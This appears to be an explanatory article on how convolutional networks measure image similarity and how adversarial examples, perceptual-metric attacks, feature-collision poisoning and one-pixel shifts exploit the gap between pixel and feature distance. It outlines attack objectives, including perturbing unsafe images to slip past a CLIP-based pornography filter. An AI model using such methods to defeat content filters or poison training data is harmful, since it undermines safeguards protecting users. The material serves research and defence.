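# Pixel similarity and feature similarity in convolutional networks, and the attacks that exploit the difference

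## Pixels, features and two ways to measure how alike images are

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model for images. It turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and uses only those numbers to assign the picture to a class, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Two pictures with nearly the same features will usually get the same class, whatever they look like to a person. Such pictures usually look alike, or at least show the same kind of thing, but similarity in features and similarity in pixels are separate measures. Attackers can exploit the difference in both directions, because a change too faint to notice can greatly alter a photograph's features, and two plainly different pictures can have identical features.

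### From pixels to features

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels with three brightness values each, for red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so one can treat it as a single point with that many coordinates, each between 0 and 1. The space of all such points is the *input space*, and nearly all of the images in it look like television static.

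The network's first layer slides small filters across the grid. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels has 27 weights, one for each of the three colours at each of the nine positions. At every position on the grid, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, an operation called convolution. The sum is large where the patch matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), the AlexNet paper, describes convolution as every unit applying the same local, linear filter.

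Next, the ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this, any stack of layers would reduce to one linear map. Pooling then shrinks the grid by replacing each small block of values with its largest value or its average. Networks repeat these steps, so a value deep in the network depends on a large region of the picture.

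The last layer before the class scores is the *penultimate layer*, with 4,096 values in AlexNet. Its values, or activations, for an image x form the *feature vector* f(x), and these vectors lie in *feature space*. (Some studies take an earlier layer instead, or several at once.) A linear classifier does the rest. For each class k it has a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ, and it computes

scoreₖ(x) = wₖ · f(x) + bₖ

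The network assigns an image to the class with the highest score. For two images x and y, the scores for class k differ by wₖ · (f(x) − f(y)), whose absolute value is at most ‖wₖ‖ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖. If the feature vectors f(x) and f(y) are equal, all the scores are equal too, however much the pixels differ.

Researchers in this field use the word "feature" to mean different things. It can mean an activation, which is one coordinate of f(x). Since 2019, researchers working on adversarial examples have often used it for any function of the image that correlates with the label, such as a texture that happens to be more common on cats; *predictive pattern* is a clearer name for that. Researchers who study how networks store concepts use it for a direction in feature space that stands for one concept, such as "striped", which can be called a *feature direction*.

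### Two distances

To say how far apart two points lie, one needs a norm. Two norms do most of the work in this literature:

‖x − y‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

‖x − y‖∞ = maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

The L2 norm measures straight-line distance, and the L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate. They can rank the same edits in opposite orders. Turning one black pixel white gives an L∞ distance of 1, the maximum, and an L2 distance of about 1.7. Changing every coordinate of a 224-by-224 image by 4/255, which is hard to see, gives an L∞ distance of 0.016 and an L2 distance of about 6.1. An attacker's *perturbation budget*, the largest pixel change allowed, therefore means little without the norm used to measure it.

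Either norm works in either space. The pixel distance is ‖x − y‖ and the feature distance is ‖f(x) − f(y)‖, and designers want them to differ. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) gives a one-pixel shift as the classic example of an invisible change that sharply increases pixel distance. In the extreme case, an image consists of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternately black and white. Moving it sideways by one pixel flips every coordinate, so the L2 distance is √150,528, or about 388, the largest possible between two images of this size. Real photographs are smoother, so the increase is smaller, but the problem is the same. Blurring an image can cause a large visible change with only a small L2 change.

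A classifier should give the same answer for a cat on the left of the frame and a cat slightly further right. Convolution helps because it applies the same filters everywhere, so when the picture moves, the pattern of activations moves with it. Pooling then discards much of the information about where in each block a pattern was. Both effects are approximate, so training has to do the rest by moving images of one class to one side of a flat boundary in feature space. *Invariance* is how far the input can change while the features stay the same, and *sensitivity* is how much the features change when the input does. A useful network needs both, along different directions in the input space. The network learns these directions in training, and it can get many of them wrong because the input space has 150,528 dimensions.

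### Feature distance and human judgement

Human judgement of similarity is different again, and hard to define. Is a red circle more like a red square or a blue circle? Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) raise that question in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, and try to avoid it in their experiment by using patches of only 64 by 64 pixels, too small to show much of a scene. They altered each patch in two ways and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which version was closer to the original. Some alterations were ordinary noise, blur and warping, some were artefacts of neural networks, and others were the output of real programs for tasks such as sharpening video or colouring photographs. The researchers collected 484,000 judgements, each taking about three seconds.

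Their measure, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), runs both patches through a network and compares activations at several convolutional layers, not at the penultimate one:

d(x, y) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖ aₗ ⊙ (x̂ₗₚ − ŷₗₚ) ‖₂²

Here x̂ₗₚ is the list of activations at layer l and position p, rescaled to length 1. Nₗ is the number of positions in the layer, and aₗ weights each filter's contribution. With all weights set to 1, the measure needs no human data. The researchers also fitted the weights to the human judgements without changing the network.

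Each measure was scored by the share of people who agreed with its choice, so picking the patch that four out of five voters preferred earned 80%. Because people often disagree with one another, a human scores only 73.9%. Pixel L2 scored 63.2%, and SSIM, a popular hand-designed measure of structural similarity, scored 63.1%. AlexNet's activations, with no fitting, scored 68.9%, a little over half of the way from pixel L2 to the human score. With fitted weights, the three networks in the study scored between 69.2% and 70.0%. An untrained network with random weights scored 64.3%, so the architecture alone explains very little of the improvement over pixels. Networks trained without labels, on tasks like reassembling a jumbled picture, came within a point or two of AlexNet.

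These gains are real but uneven. On ordinary distortions, which include shifts and warps, the best unfitted network beat pixel L2 by 73.3% to 59.9%. On the output of real programs, AlexNet's lead was 65.0% to 60.3%. On an older benchmark without such geometric changes, AlexNet did only about as well as the best hand-designed measure. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether matching human preference requires deep features and offers a measure built on linear prediction instead. It also cites a 2022 finding by Kumar and colleagues that better classifiers can make worse measures of similarity, which seems to conflict with the 2018 suggestion that features good for one visual task are good for the others.

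### When someone attacks the measure

All of those scores come from distortions that nobody designed to defeat LPIPS, but Kettunen and his co-authors designed two attacks to do so. In the first, they changed a photograph's pixels to be closer to those of an unrelated photograph, while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. Over 30 photographs, the results looked nothing like the originals and were about 16 times as far from them in L2 as the noisy copies were. In the second, they kept the pixel change small and raised the LPIPS distance to 3.1 times the average distance between two different photographs in the set.

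The second derivatives of the distance explain how both can happen. For a small change v to an image x₀, the distance is approximately ½ vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of those derivatives, and the eigenvalues of H give the rate at which distance grows along each direction. For LPIPS, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest averaged about 112 million, so a tiny edit along a steep direction produces a large distance, while a large edit along a flat one barely changes it. E-LPIPS, which averages LPIPS over many random shifts, flips, recolourings and rescalings of both images, cut the ratio to about 25,600 and weakened both attacks, with no loss of agreement with people's judgements.

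In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) ran a broader comparison. They kept the 12,227 cases from the 2018 data in which all five voters agreed, took the patch that both people and the measure ranked as closer, and altered it until the measure's ranking reversed. One attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in whichever direction most increases the error, here within an L∞ budget of just under 4/255. Another changed a single pixel. DISTS in the table is a deep measure designed to tolerate small distortions.

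| Measure | Agreement with unanimous voters | Rankings reversed by PGD | Rankings reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG, a deeper network) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS matches people far better than pixel distance does and breaks far more easily under PGD. It's tempting to read a law into that, but DISTS is nearly as accurate as LPIPS and held up better than raw pixels against PGD. (The researchers checked by eye that the changes were invisible; they did not run a new vote on the altered patches.)

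*R-LPIPS* (2023) attributes the weakness to deep features, whose sensitivity to adversarial changes carries over to any measure built on them. It uses *adversarial training*, which means training on worst-case altered images so that small pixel changes no longer alter the output. *LipSim* (2023) instead builds a network that is mathematically guaranteed to satisfy ‖f(x) − f(y)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − y‖₂, so the feature distance between two images can never exceed their pixel distance. Both methods match human judgments of similarity less closely as a result.

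The most recent results are better. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested DreamSim, a measure that combines three large image encoders, on NIGHTS, a set of human judgements about full-size synthetic images. It agreed with people 96.2% of the time, and 0.5% of the time once an attacker could change each coordinate of the reference image by 4/255. Guessing would score 50%. They then took CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and retrained it adversarially. One version of the training minimises

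max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 of ‖f₀(x) − f(x + δ)‖₂²

where f₀ is the original encoder and f the new one. In words: find the small pixel change δ that moves the features furthest, then adjust the network so that they move less. The sturdiest model, a convolutional one that used a related training method with class labels, scored 95.0% without an attack and 87.2% under it. Even before any tuning on human judgements, adversarial training had raised that encoder's agreement with people from 87.2% to 92.3%. The researchers' guess is that it suppresses "non-robust features", meaning predictive patterns, that carry little meaning for people. On the small patches of the 2018 study, though, the same tuned model fell from 74.7% to 29.2% under attack, so the repair is far from general.

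### Attacks at test time and at training time

Reversing a similarity ranking is one of a wider class of attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by when they happen. At test time, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained network. An *adversarial example* is an input altered on purpose so that the network misjudges it. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that it should still resemble a valid input to a human. At training time, the attacker alters the data the network learns from, which is called *data poisoning*. In a *clean-label* attack, the poisoner can't control the labels, so each poisoned image has to pass for an ordinary member of its class.

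Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between, and Croce and colleagues show that partial knowledge can be enough for a strong attack. They attacked the detector that the makers of LAION-5B, a huge public image collection, used to filter out pornography. The detector is a small classifier on top of a public CLIP encoder, and it caught 99.6% of unsafe test images. Using only the encoder, the researchers altered each unsafe image, within an L∞ budget of 8/255, to bring its features close to those of 16 harmless pictures. The detector then caught 28.2% of the unsafe images. When the researchers also had full access to the classifier, it caught none.

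An attacker who doesn't even have the encoder can build the attack on a different network and hope it also works on the target. An attack's ability to carry over in this way is called *transferability*. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 altered patches using only the AlexNet version of LPIPS. In their strongest test, which combined slight warping with PGD, those patches reversed 43% of the VGG version's correct rankings and 12% of pixel L2's.

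How well a poisoner can predict an image's features depends on how the victim trains. In *transfer learning*, the victim downloads a trained feature extractor, keeps f fixed, and trains only the classifier weights wₖ and bₖ on new images. *End-to-end training* adjusts every layer. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that most transfer learning starts from a few standard public models. A poisoner who has the same model can compute exactly what features the victim's network will give an image before planting it. The poisoner can then try to create a *feature collision*, an image close to its own class in pixels and close to a chosen test image in features. Under end-to-end training, f changes, partly in response to the poison, so two images that collided at the start may be far apart in feature space by the end.

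## How small pixel changes grow through the layers of AlexNet

Most of the attacks described so far need a small change in pixels to cause a large change in features. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found such a change for every image they tried, and calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a change in its input.

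### Photographs relabelled as "ostrich"

For an image x and a wrong label l, the researchers wanted the smallest change r that would make the network assign that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here C(x) is the class the network gives to x, and m is the number of coordinates. The second condition keeps every brightness value within its legal range. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so the attack uses a standard optimiser to minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l). The loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability, and c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. The attack searches over c for a small r that still produces the wrong label.

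The method altered correctly classified photographs of other things so that AlexNet labeled them "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per coordinate, was 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. For a 224-by-224 image, that is an L2 distance of about 2.5, not much more than the distance of 1.7 that comes from turning one black pixel white. The researchers chose their printed examples at random and had to magnify the differences tenfold to show them.

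Random changes of this size do almost nothing. The evidence comes from small networks without convolutions that classify MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, designed changes with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. In the same network, random noise of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. In another demonstration, accuracy was still 51% with noise of 1, which made the digits hardly readable.

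The designed changes also sometimes fooled networks that the attack had not used. The researchers split the training digits in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. Altered digits that always fooled one network also fooled the other 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

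### How far each layer can stretch a change

Szegedy and colleagues then asked how much a network could amplify a small change at all. Most layers in AlexNet compute max(0, Wx + b), where W holds the weights and b the constants. If the input changes by r, the output changes by at most

‖max(0, W(x + r) + b) − max(0, Wx + b)‖ ≤ ‖Wr‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖r‖

The first inequality holds because ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. For example, 5 and −3 are 8 apart, and ReLU turns them into 5 and 0, which are 5 apart. The constants b cancel. In the last step, ‖W‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. For a fully connected layer, this is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. A convolution is also a linear map, but its matrix is very large, so the researchers used a Fourier transform to break it into one small matrix per spatial frequency and took the largest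 norm among them.

Because each layer's output is the next layer's input, the limits multiply.

| Layer of AlexNet | Largest stretch | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 (penultimate features) | 4 | about 198,000 |
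| Fully connected 3 (class scores) | 4 | about 793,000 |

The products in the table leave out pooling and normalisation layers, both of which can increase distances. Max pooling can't increase the L2 distance if its blocks don't overlap, because the largest value in a block can't change by more than the largest change inside the block. AlexNet's blocks do overlap, since they are 3 by 3 and start two positions apart. One value can therefore be the largest in four blocks at once, and a pooling layer can then double the L2 distance. Szegedy and colleagues analyse a normalisation layer that divides x by (ε + ‖x‖²)^γ, which multiplies distances by at most ε^(−γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, that limit is 10.

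The figure of 198,000 is an upper limit and doesn't prove that any attack exists. A change would grow that much only if it left each layer in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, and passed through every ReLU without loss. Suppose one layer multiplies horizontal distances by 10 and vertical ones by 0.1, and the next does the reverse. The product of their limits is 100, yet together they leave every distance unchanged. A small product, however, would rule out large effects from small changes. Szegedy and colleagues therefore suggested penalising large norms during training. *LipSim*, the similarity measure, applies the same idea more strictly, so that its feature distances can't exceed pixel distances.

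The figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying all the penultimate features by ten and dividing the classifier's weights by ten leaves every class score unchanged but makes the limit for the features ten times larger. A displacement in feature space therefore means little unless it is compared with the ordinary distances between images in that space.

### How far the features move in practice

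Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, made that comparison. They took the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and altered each in ten ways, aiming at the ten classes that the networks rated least likely. Each attack targeted AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together. From activations in the last convolutional layer, which comes before the penultimate one in AlexNet and VGG-16, they calculated two ratios:

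r₁ = (average distance from the altered image to real images of its original class) ÷ (average distance among real images of that class)

r₂ = (average distance from the altered image to real images of the target class) ÷ (average distance between real images of the two classes)

An image whose features had stayed typical of its own class would score about 1 on both.

| Network | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ after adversarial training | r₂ after adversarial training |
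|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

In AlexNet, the altered images were only 7% further from their own class than real members of that class are from one another, but they were 20% closer to the target class than expected. This was enough to cut accuracy from 54.5% to 0.3%. These percentages don't measure how much AlexNet amplified the pixel changes, because they don't compare each altered image with its original.

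The altered images' features weren't typical of the target class, either. Dong and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and measured how well each image matched the class the network assigned it. This separated altered images from real ones with a score of 0.82 for AlexNet and 0.93 for ResNet-18, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack optimised only the label, so it didn't require the features to be typical of the class.

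For adversarial training, the researchers added a penalty on the feature distance between each photograph and its altered version. AlexNet's accuracy rose to 41.4% on the altered set and fell by about five points on unaltered photographs. The 41.4% figure overstates the defence's strength, because the researchers had made those altered images against the old weights. A one-step attack against the new weights, which changed each coordinate by 5/255, reduced AlexNet's accuracy to 3.8%.

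### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that designed changes have much larger effects than random ones because adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling almost never finds even though they are close to nearly every image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation that needs only a linear function and many coordinates. If a unit computes w · x and the image changes by η, the output changes by w · η. When no coordinate may change by more than ε, the change that increases the output most is η = ε sign(w), which moves each coordinate in the direction that raises the output. The output then increases by εmn, where n is the number of coordinates and m is the average absolute value of the weights.

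Suppose a unit has 150,528 weights, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01, and every input coordinate changes by 1/255. If the changes match the signs of the weights, the output moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the output typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. Both changes have the same L∞ and L2 norms, but the first has about 388 times the effect of the second. Weights of equal size are the most favourable case for the attacker, and the ratio falls to about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve.

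Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ReLU and similar units keep them close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method changes an image by

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

where J is the loss for the correct label y, and its gradient stands in for the weights. One such step with ε = 0.007 changed the class that GoogLeNet, a deep convolutional network, gave to a photograph. On MNIST, steps of 0.25, which are visible but leave the digits readable, produced an error rate of 99.9% in a linear classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network. Training the deeper network on digits with random changes of ±0.25 hardly helped, with errors at 86.2%. A somewhat larger version trained on the designed changes had an error rate of 17.9%.

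The success of one straight step is good evidence that the gradient points in a useful direction, but weaker evidence that the network behaves linearly along the way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this linearity with a method that finds exactly where a straight line through the input space crosses from one linear piece of a ReLU network to another. The original image and its altered version lay on different pieces, with more crossings along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. This refutes the assumption that the network is a single linear function near the image. The adding-up argument can still hold approximately, since an output can change slope many times and still mostly rise.

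The idea of isolated pockets has done worse. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 test images of 32 by 32 pixels and searched for the nearest class boundary, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. In a normally trained network, the changes became noticeable to the eye only after about the fiftieth. The researchers also sampled random mixtures of these directions, and the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added more. That fits Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples fill broad regions. The boundaries were curved, though, and adversarial training made them both flatter and more distant. (The sampled distances cover only directions that reached a boundary before leaving the legal range of brightness, at least 40% of them in the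 normally trained network.)

Other explanations start from the features, such as superposition, in which a layer stores more feature directions than it has dimensions. A 2015 experiment tested the linear explanation on attacks that match a whole feature vector instead of changing a label.

### Larger images

The linear argument, that tiny effects add up over coordinates, doesn't establish whether larger images are easier to attack. Neighbouring pixels in a sharp photograph mostly repeat one another, and in a larger image the evidence for the right class also adds up over more coordinates.

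Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, tested this by shrinking the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks on three tasks: recognising vegetable seeds, recognising dishes, and identifying which of ten image generators had made a picture. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per coordinate enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this threshold for the most robust network at each size, and the L2 distance calculated from it.

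| Task | Squared change per coordinate, 64 pixels | Same, 400 pixels | Fall | L2 distance, 64 → 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 15 times | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Dishes | 0.000315 | 0.0000566 | 6 times | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| Image generators | 0.0000711 | 0.00000328 | 22 times | 0.9 → 1.3 |

Whether larger images are easier to attack depends on the norm. The change to each coordinate shrank, which makes an attack harder to see, but there are 39 times as many coordinates and the total L2 distance went up. One exception was an undefended ResNet-50 on the image-generator task, where the distance fell from about 0.29 to 0.16. If a network averaged each 400-pixel image down to 64 pixels and then applied the 64-pixel classifier, an attacker would need about the same change per coordinate as at 64 pixels. Attacks on the real networks needed much less, so by this measure the extra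 resolution made the networks more vulnerable.

The cause is still unknown. According to one family of theorems, adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions if each class is spread widely enough through the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of coordinates grows. With those volumes, the best-known theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The size of the network's own input can't be the full explanation either, because one of their four designs used a CLIP encoder, which always receives images of 224 by 224 pixels, and that design's threshold on the dishes still fell by a factor of 6.5.

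### One-pixel shifts and aliasing

Features can also change sharply without an attack. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss cut a square out of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, resized it to fit the network, and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel. ResNet-50's predicted class changed for 6% or 14% of the images, depending on which software package supplied the network. When they shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the rates were 20% and 29%. They moved every image the same way and didn't search for a damaging shift.

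Shifting an image by one pixel exposes a different problem from the ostrich examples, because the network responds to a change it should ignore. The shift can already be large in pixel distance, so the features can change without the network amplifying anything. Convolution alone would handle shifts perfectly, since the sum of the activations would stay the same. But most networks also subsample, calculating a layer's output only at every second position, or every fourth in AlexNet's first layer. The sampling theorem requires at least two samples for each cycle of the finest detail in a signal. Detail too fine to meet this requirement turns into a false pattern that depends on where the samples fall, which is called aliasing.

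Azulay and Weiss give an example with a single spike that moves by one position. The table extends their example with a row for subsampling without blur.

| Step | Spike in fourth place | Spike in third place | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original signal | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Keep every second value | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Blur the original instead | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 and 16 |
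| Keep every second blurred value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 and 8 |
| Subtract 5 and apply ReLU | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 and 1 |

Blurring before subsampling keeps the sum of a feature map's values the same when the image shifts, but ReLU then brings back sharp detail and the sums differ again. The problem gets worse with depth. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the early layers of three networks, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose in later layers. InceptionResNetV2 subsamples by a total factor of 60 in each direction, so its architecture guarantees identical features for only one shift in 3,600.

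Training on randomly shifted crops teaches a network to ignore shifts in typical photographs. Azulay and Weiss measured how close each test image lay to its ten nearest training images in ResNet-50's feature space. One-pixel shifts almost never changed the class of the closest images, but they changed the class of the most distant ones nearly 30% of the time. Photographers tend to centre their subjects and fill the frame, so the networks had learned to ignore shifts mainly in pictures composed that way. With blur added before each subsampling step, as Richard Zhang proposed in 2019, one-pixel shifts still changed the class of small pictures on a black background about 15% of the time. Removing subsampling altogether made a small network exactly invariant to shifts, but this takes too much computation for large images.

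In newer networks, class labels are more stable under small shifts than features are. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested this by moving the crop by one pixel and checking whether the predicted class changed and whether the image got a different nearest neighbour in feature space among 1,300 images of the same class. It used both random shifts and the worst available one-pixel shift. In the table, open-CLIP and DINOv2 are large encoders trained on huge image collections, and AFC is a convolutional network designed to avoid aliasing.

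| Network | Class changes, random shift | Class changes, worst shift | Neighbour changes, random shift | Neighbour changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
| open-CLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 10.2% |

The neighbour test is strict because two of the 1,300 images in a class may be almost equally close, and a tiny shift in the features can then swap their order. Even so, a system that retrieves images by their features would return different results for images that nobody could tell apart.

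AFC is perfectly stable when pixels that leave one edge of the image reappear at the opposite edge, but when a real camera moves, new scenery enters the frame. Shifman and Weiss's remedy leaves the network unchanged. It scores every possible crop of the image with a fixed formula and gives the network the highest-scoring one, so two shifted copies usually yield the same crop. For DINOv2, this reduced neighbour changes under the worst shift to 4.9%, but accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

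Redesigned architectures have since become less sensitive to shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a vision transformer, a type of network built on attention between image patches, whose predictions stay the same under 99.2% of random whole-pixel shifts, up from 83.7% for the standard version, with no loss of accuracy. In these shifts, again, pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) reports 100% consistency for a convolutional network on three sets of small images. Standard designs are still sensitive to shifts. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), a VGG-based network that averages its final activations over all positions still fails in regular bands, at shifts that disrupt the boundaries of its pooling blocks.

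Small changes to a picture can also change how models answer questions about it. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often changed their answers when a picture shifted by a few pixels. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) found that slight changes in exposure could change the answers of more recent models.

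## Giving one photograph the features of another: the 2015 Toronto experiment

The ostrich attack and its successors target a label, and the features change only as a by-product. In 2015, Sabour, Cao and colleagues at the University of Toronto targeted the features instead. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), they altered a photograph so slightly that it looked unchanged, yet gave it nearly the same features as an unrelated photograph of their choice.

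### The objective

The attack starts from two photographs: a source s, which the attacker alters, and a guide g, whose features the result should copy. It looks for the image x that solves

minimise ‖f(x) − f(g)‖₂² subject to ‖x − s‖∞ ≤ δ

where f gives the activations of whichever layer the attacker has chosen. An optimiser calculates how the feature distance depends on each pixel value, adjusts all the values together and repeats, never letting any value move more than δ from the source. The researchers mostly used δ = 10 out of 255, and found the changes hard to see. For an image of 227 by 227 pixels, this allows an L2 distance of up to 15.4, about six times the average for the ostrich photographs.

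No label appears in the formula. A label attack succeeds as soon as the wrong class has the highest score, which is true across a huge region of feature space. Feature matching aims at a single point. The researchers did most of their tests on CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, where the attack has to get all 4,096 values of the penultimate layer, called FC7, roughly right at once. In return, a good match fools any classifier that relies on those features, even one that somebody trains later. (Other researchers later used the same objective to make poisoned training images.)

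### How close the features came

For 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, with δ = 10, CaffeNet assigned 95 of the altered images to the guide's class and none to the source's. Five other networks assigned between 97% and 100% of altered images to the guide's class.

The researchers also measured distances for more than 20,000 pairs, though these used only 20 different source photographs. Their main measure was the ratio

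‖f(x) − f(g)‖ ÷ ‖f(s) − f(g)‖

which is 1 if the attack makes no progress and 0 if the match is perfect. At FC7 the ratio averaged 0.32 with δ = 5 and 0.12 with δ = 10. An image that has covered all but 12% of the way to the guide must be at least 88% of that distance from its own source. At δ = 10, only 8% of the altered images were closer to their source than two photographs of the source's class are on average. By this measure, an altered photograph of a car usually resembles its own original less than two different cars resemble each other.

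Distances in feature space are hard to interpret when some regions are more crowded than others, so the researchers also compared nearest neighbours. The table gives the share of altered images that had the same three nearest neighbours as their guide, or at least two of the same three. For the last column, the researchers ranked images within their class by average distance to their three nearest neighbours, then calculated the difference between the altered image's rank and the guide's.

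| Network | All three neighbours shared | At least two shared | Median gap in rank, percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 71% | 95% | 6.0 |
| AlexNet | 72% | 97% | 5.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 87% | 100% | 1.9 |
| VGG CNN-S | 84% | 100% | 3.3 |
| AlexNet trained on scenes | 91% | 100% | 1.2 |
| AlexNet trained on scenes and objects | 85% | 100% | 1.3 |

### Whether the altered features look natural

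A feature vector can lie near a real image's vector and still be unusual, for instance by differing from it in a direction in which real images never vary. To check, the researchers took the guide's 20 nearest neighbours and fitted a bell-shaped distribution, centred on the guide, to 15 of them. They then compared the altered image's likelihood under that distribution with the likelihoods of the other five and of some more distant neighbours. They also measured the angle at each of the 15 neighbours between the line to the altered image and the line to the guide, and averaged the cosines of these angles. On both tests, the altered images were consistent with the real ones, whether the guide came from the training set or the validation set.

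This evidence is weaker than it looks. Both scores are highest at the guide itself, so an image very close to the guide will score well almost automatically. The tests confirm that the match is close, but they provide less evidence about whether the small remaining error is natural.

By contrast, when the researchers fitted the same kind of distribution around the nearest neighbour of each label-attack image, it described those images poorly. They also measured how much the active units for each altered image overlapped with those for its source, dividing the number active for both images by the number active for either.

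| Layer of CaffeNet | Active units shared with the source, feature matching | Same, label attack |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 78% | 94% |
| Convolution 3 | 60% | 85% |
| Convolution 5 | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

With feature matching, the altered image and its source activate mostly the same units in the early layers but almost entirely different ones by FC7. Some of the difference between the two attacks probably comes from the size of the pixel changes, since the label attack searches for the smallest change that works, while feature matching can change pixels by up to the limit δ.

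Sabour and colleagues also reconstructed images from the activations of their altered images, using a method Mahendran and Vedaldi published in 2014. The method searches for an image whose activations at a given layer match a given set. Reconstructions from the lower layers looked more like the source, and those from the higher layers looked like the guide. When the attack matched features at the third convolutional layer instead of FC7, the reconstruction from that layer was a mixture of the two photographs. Early layers are generally harder to match. At the second convolutional layer, the ratio was still 0.66 with δ = 10.

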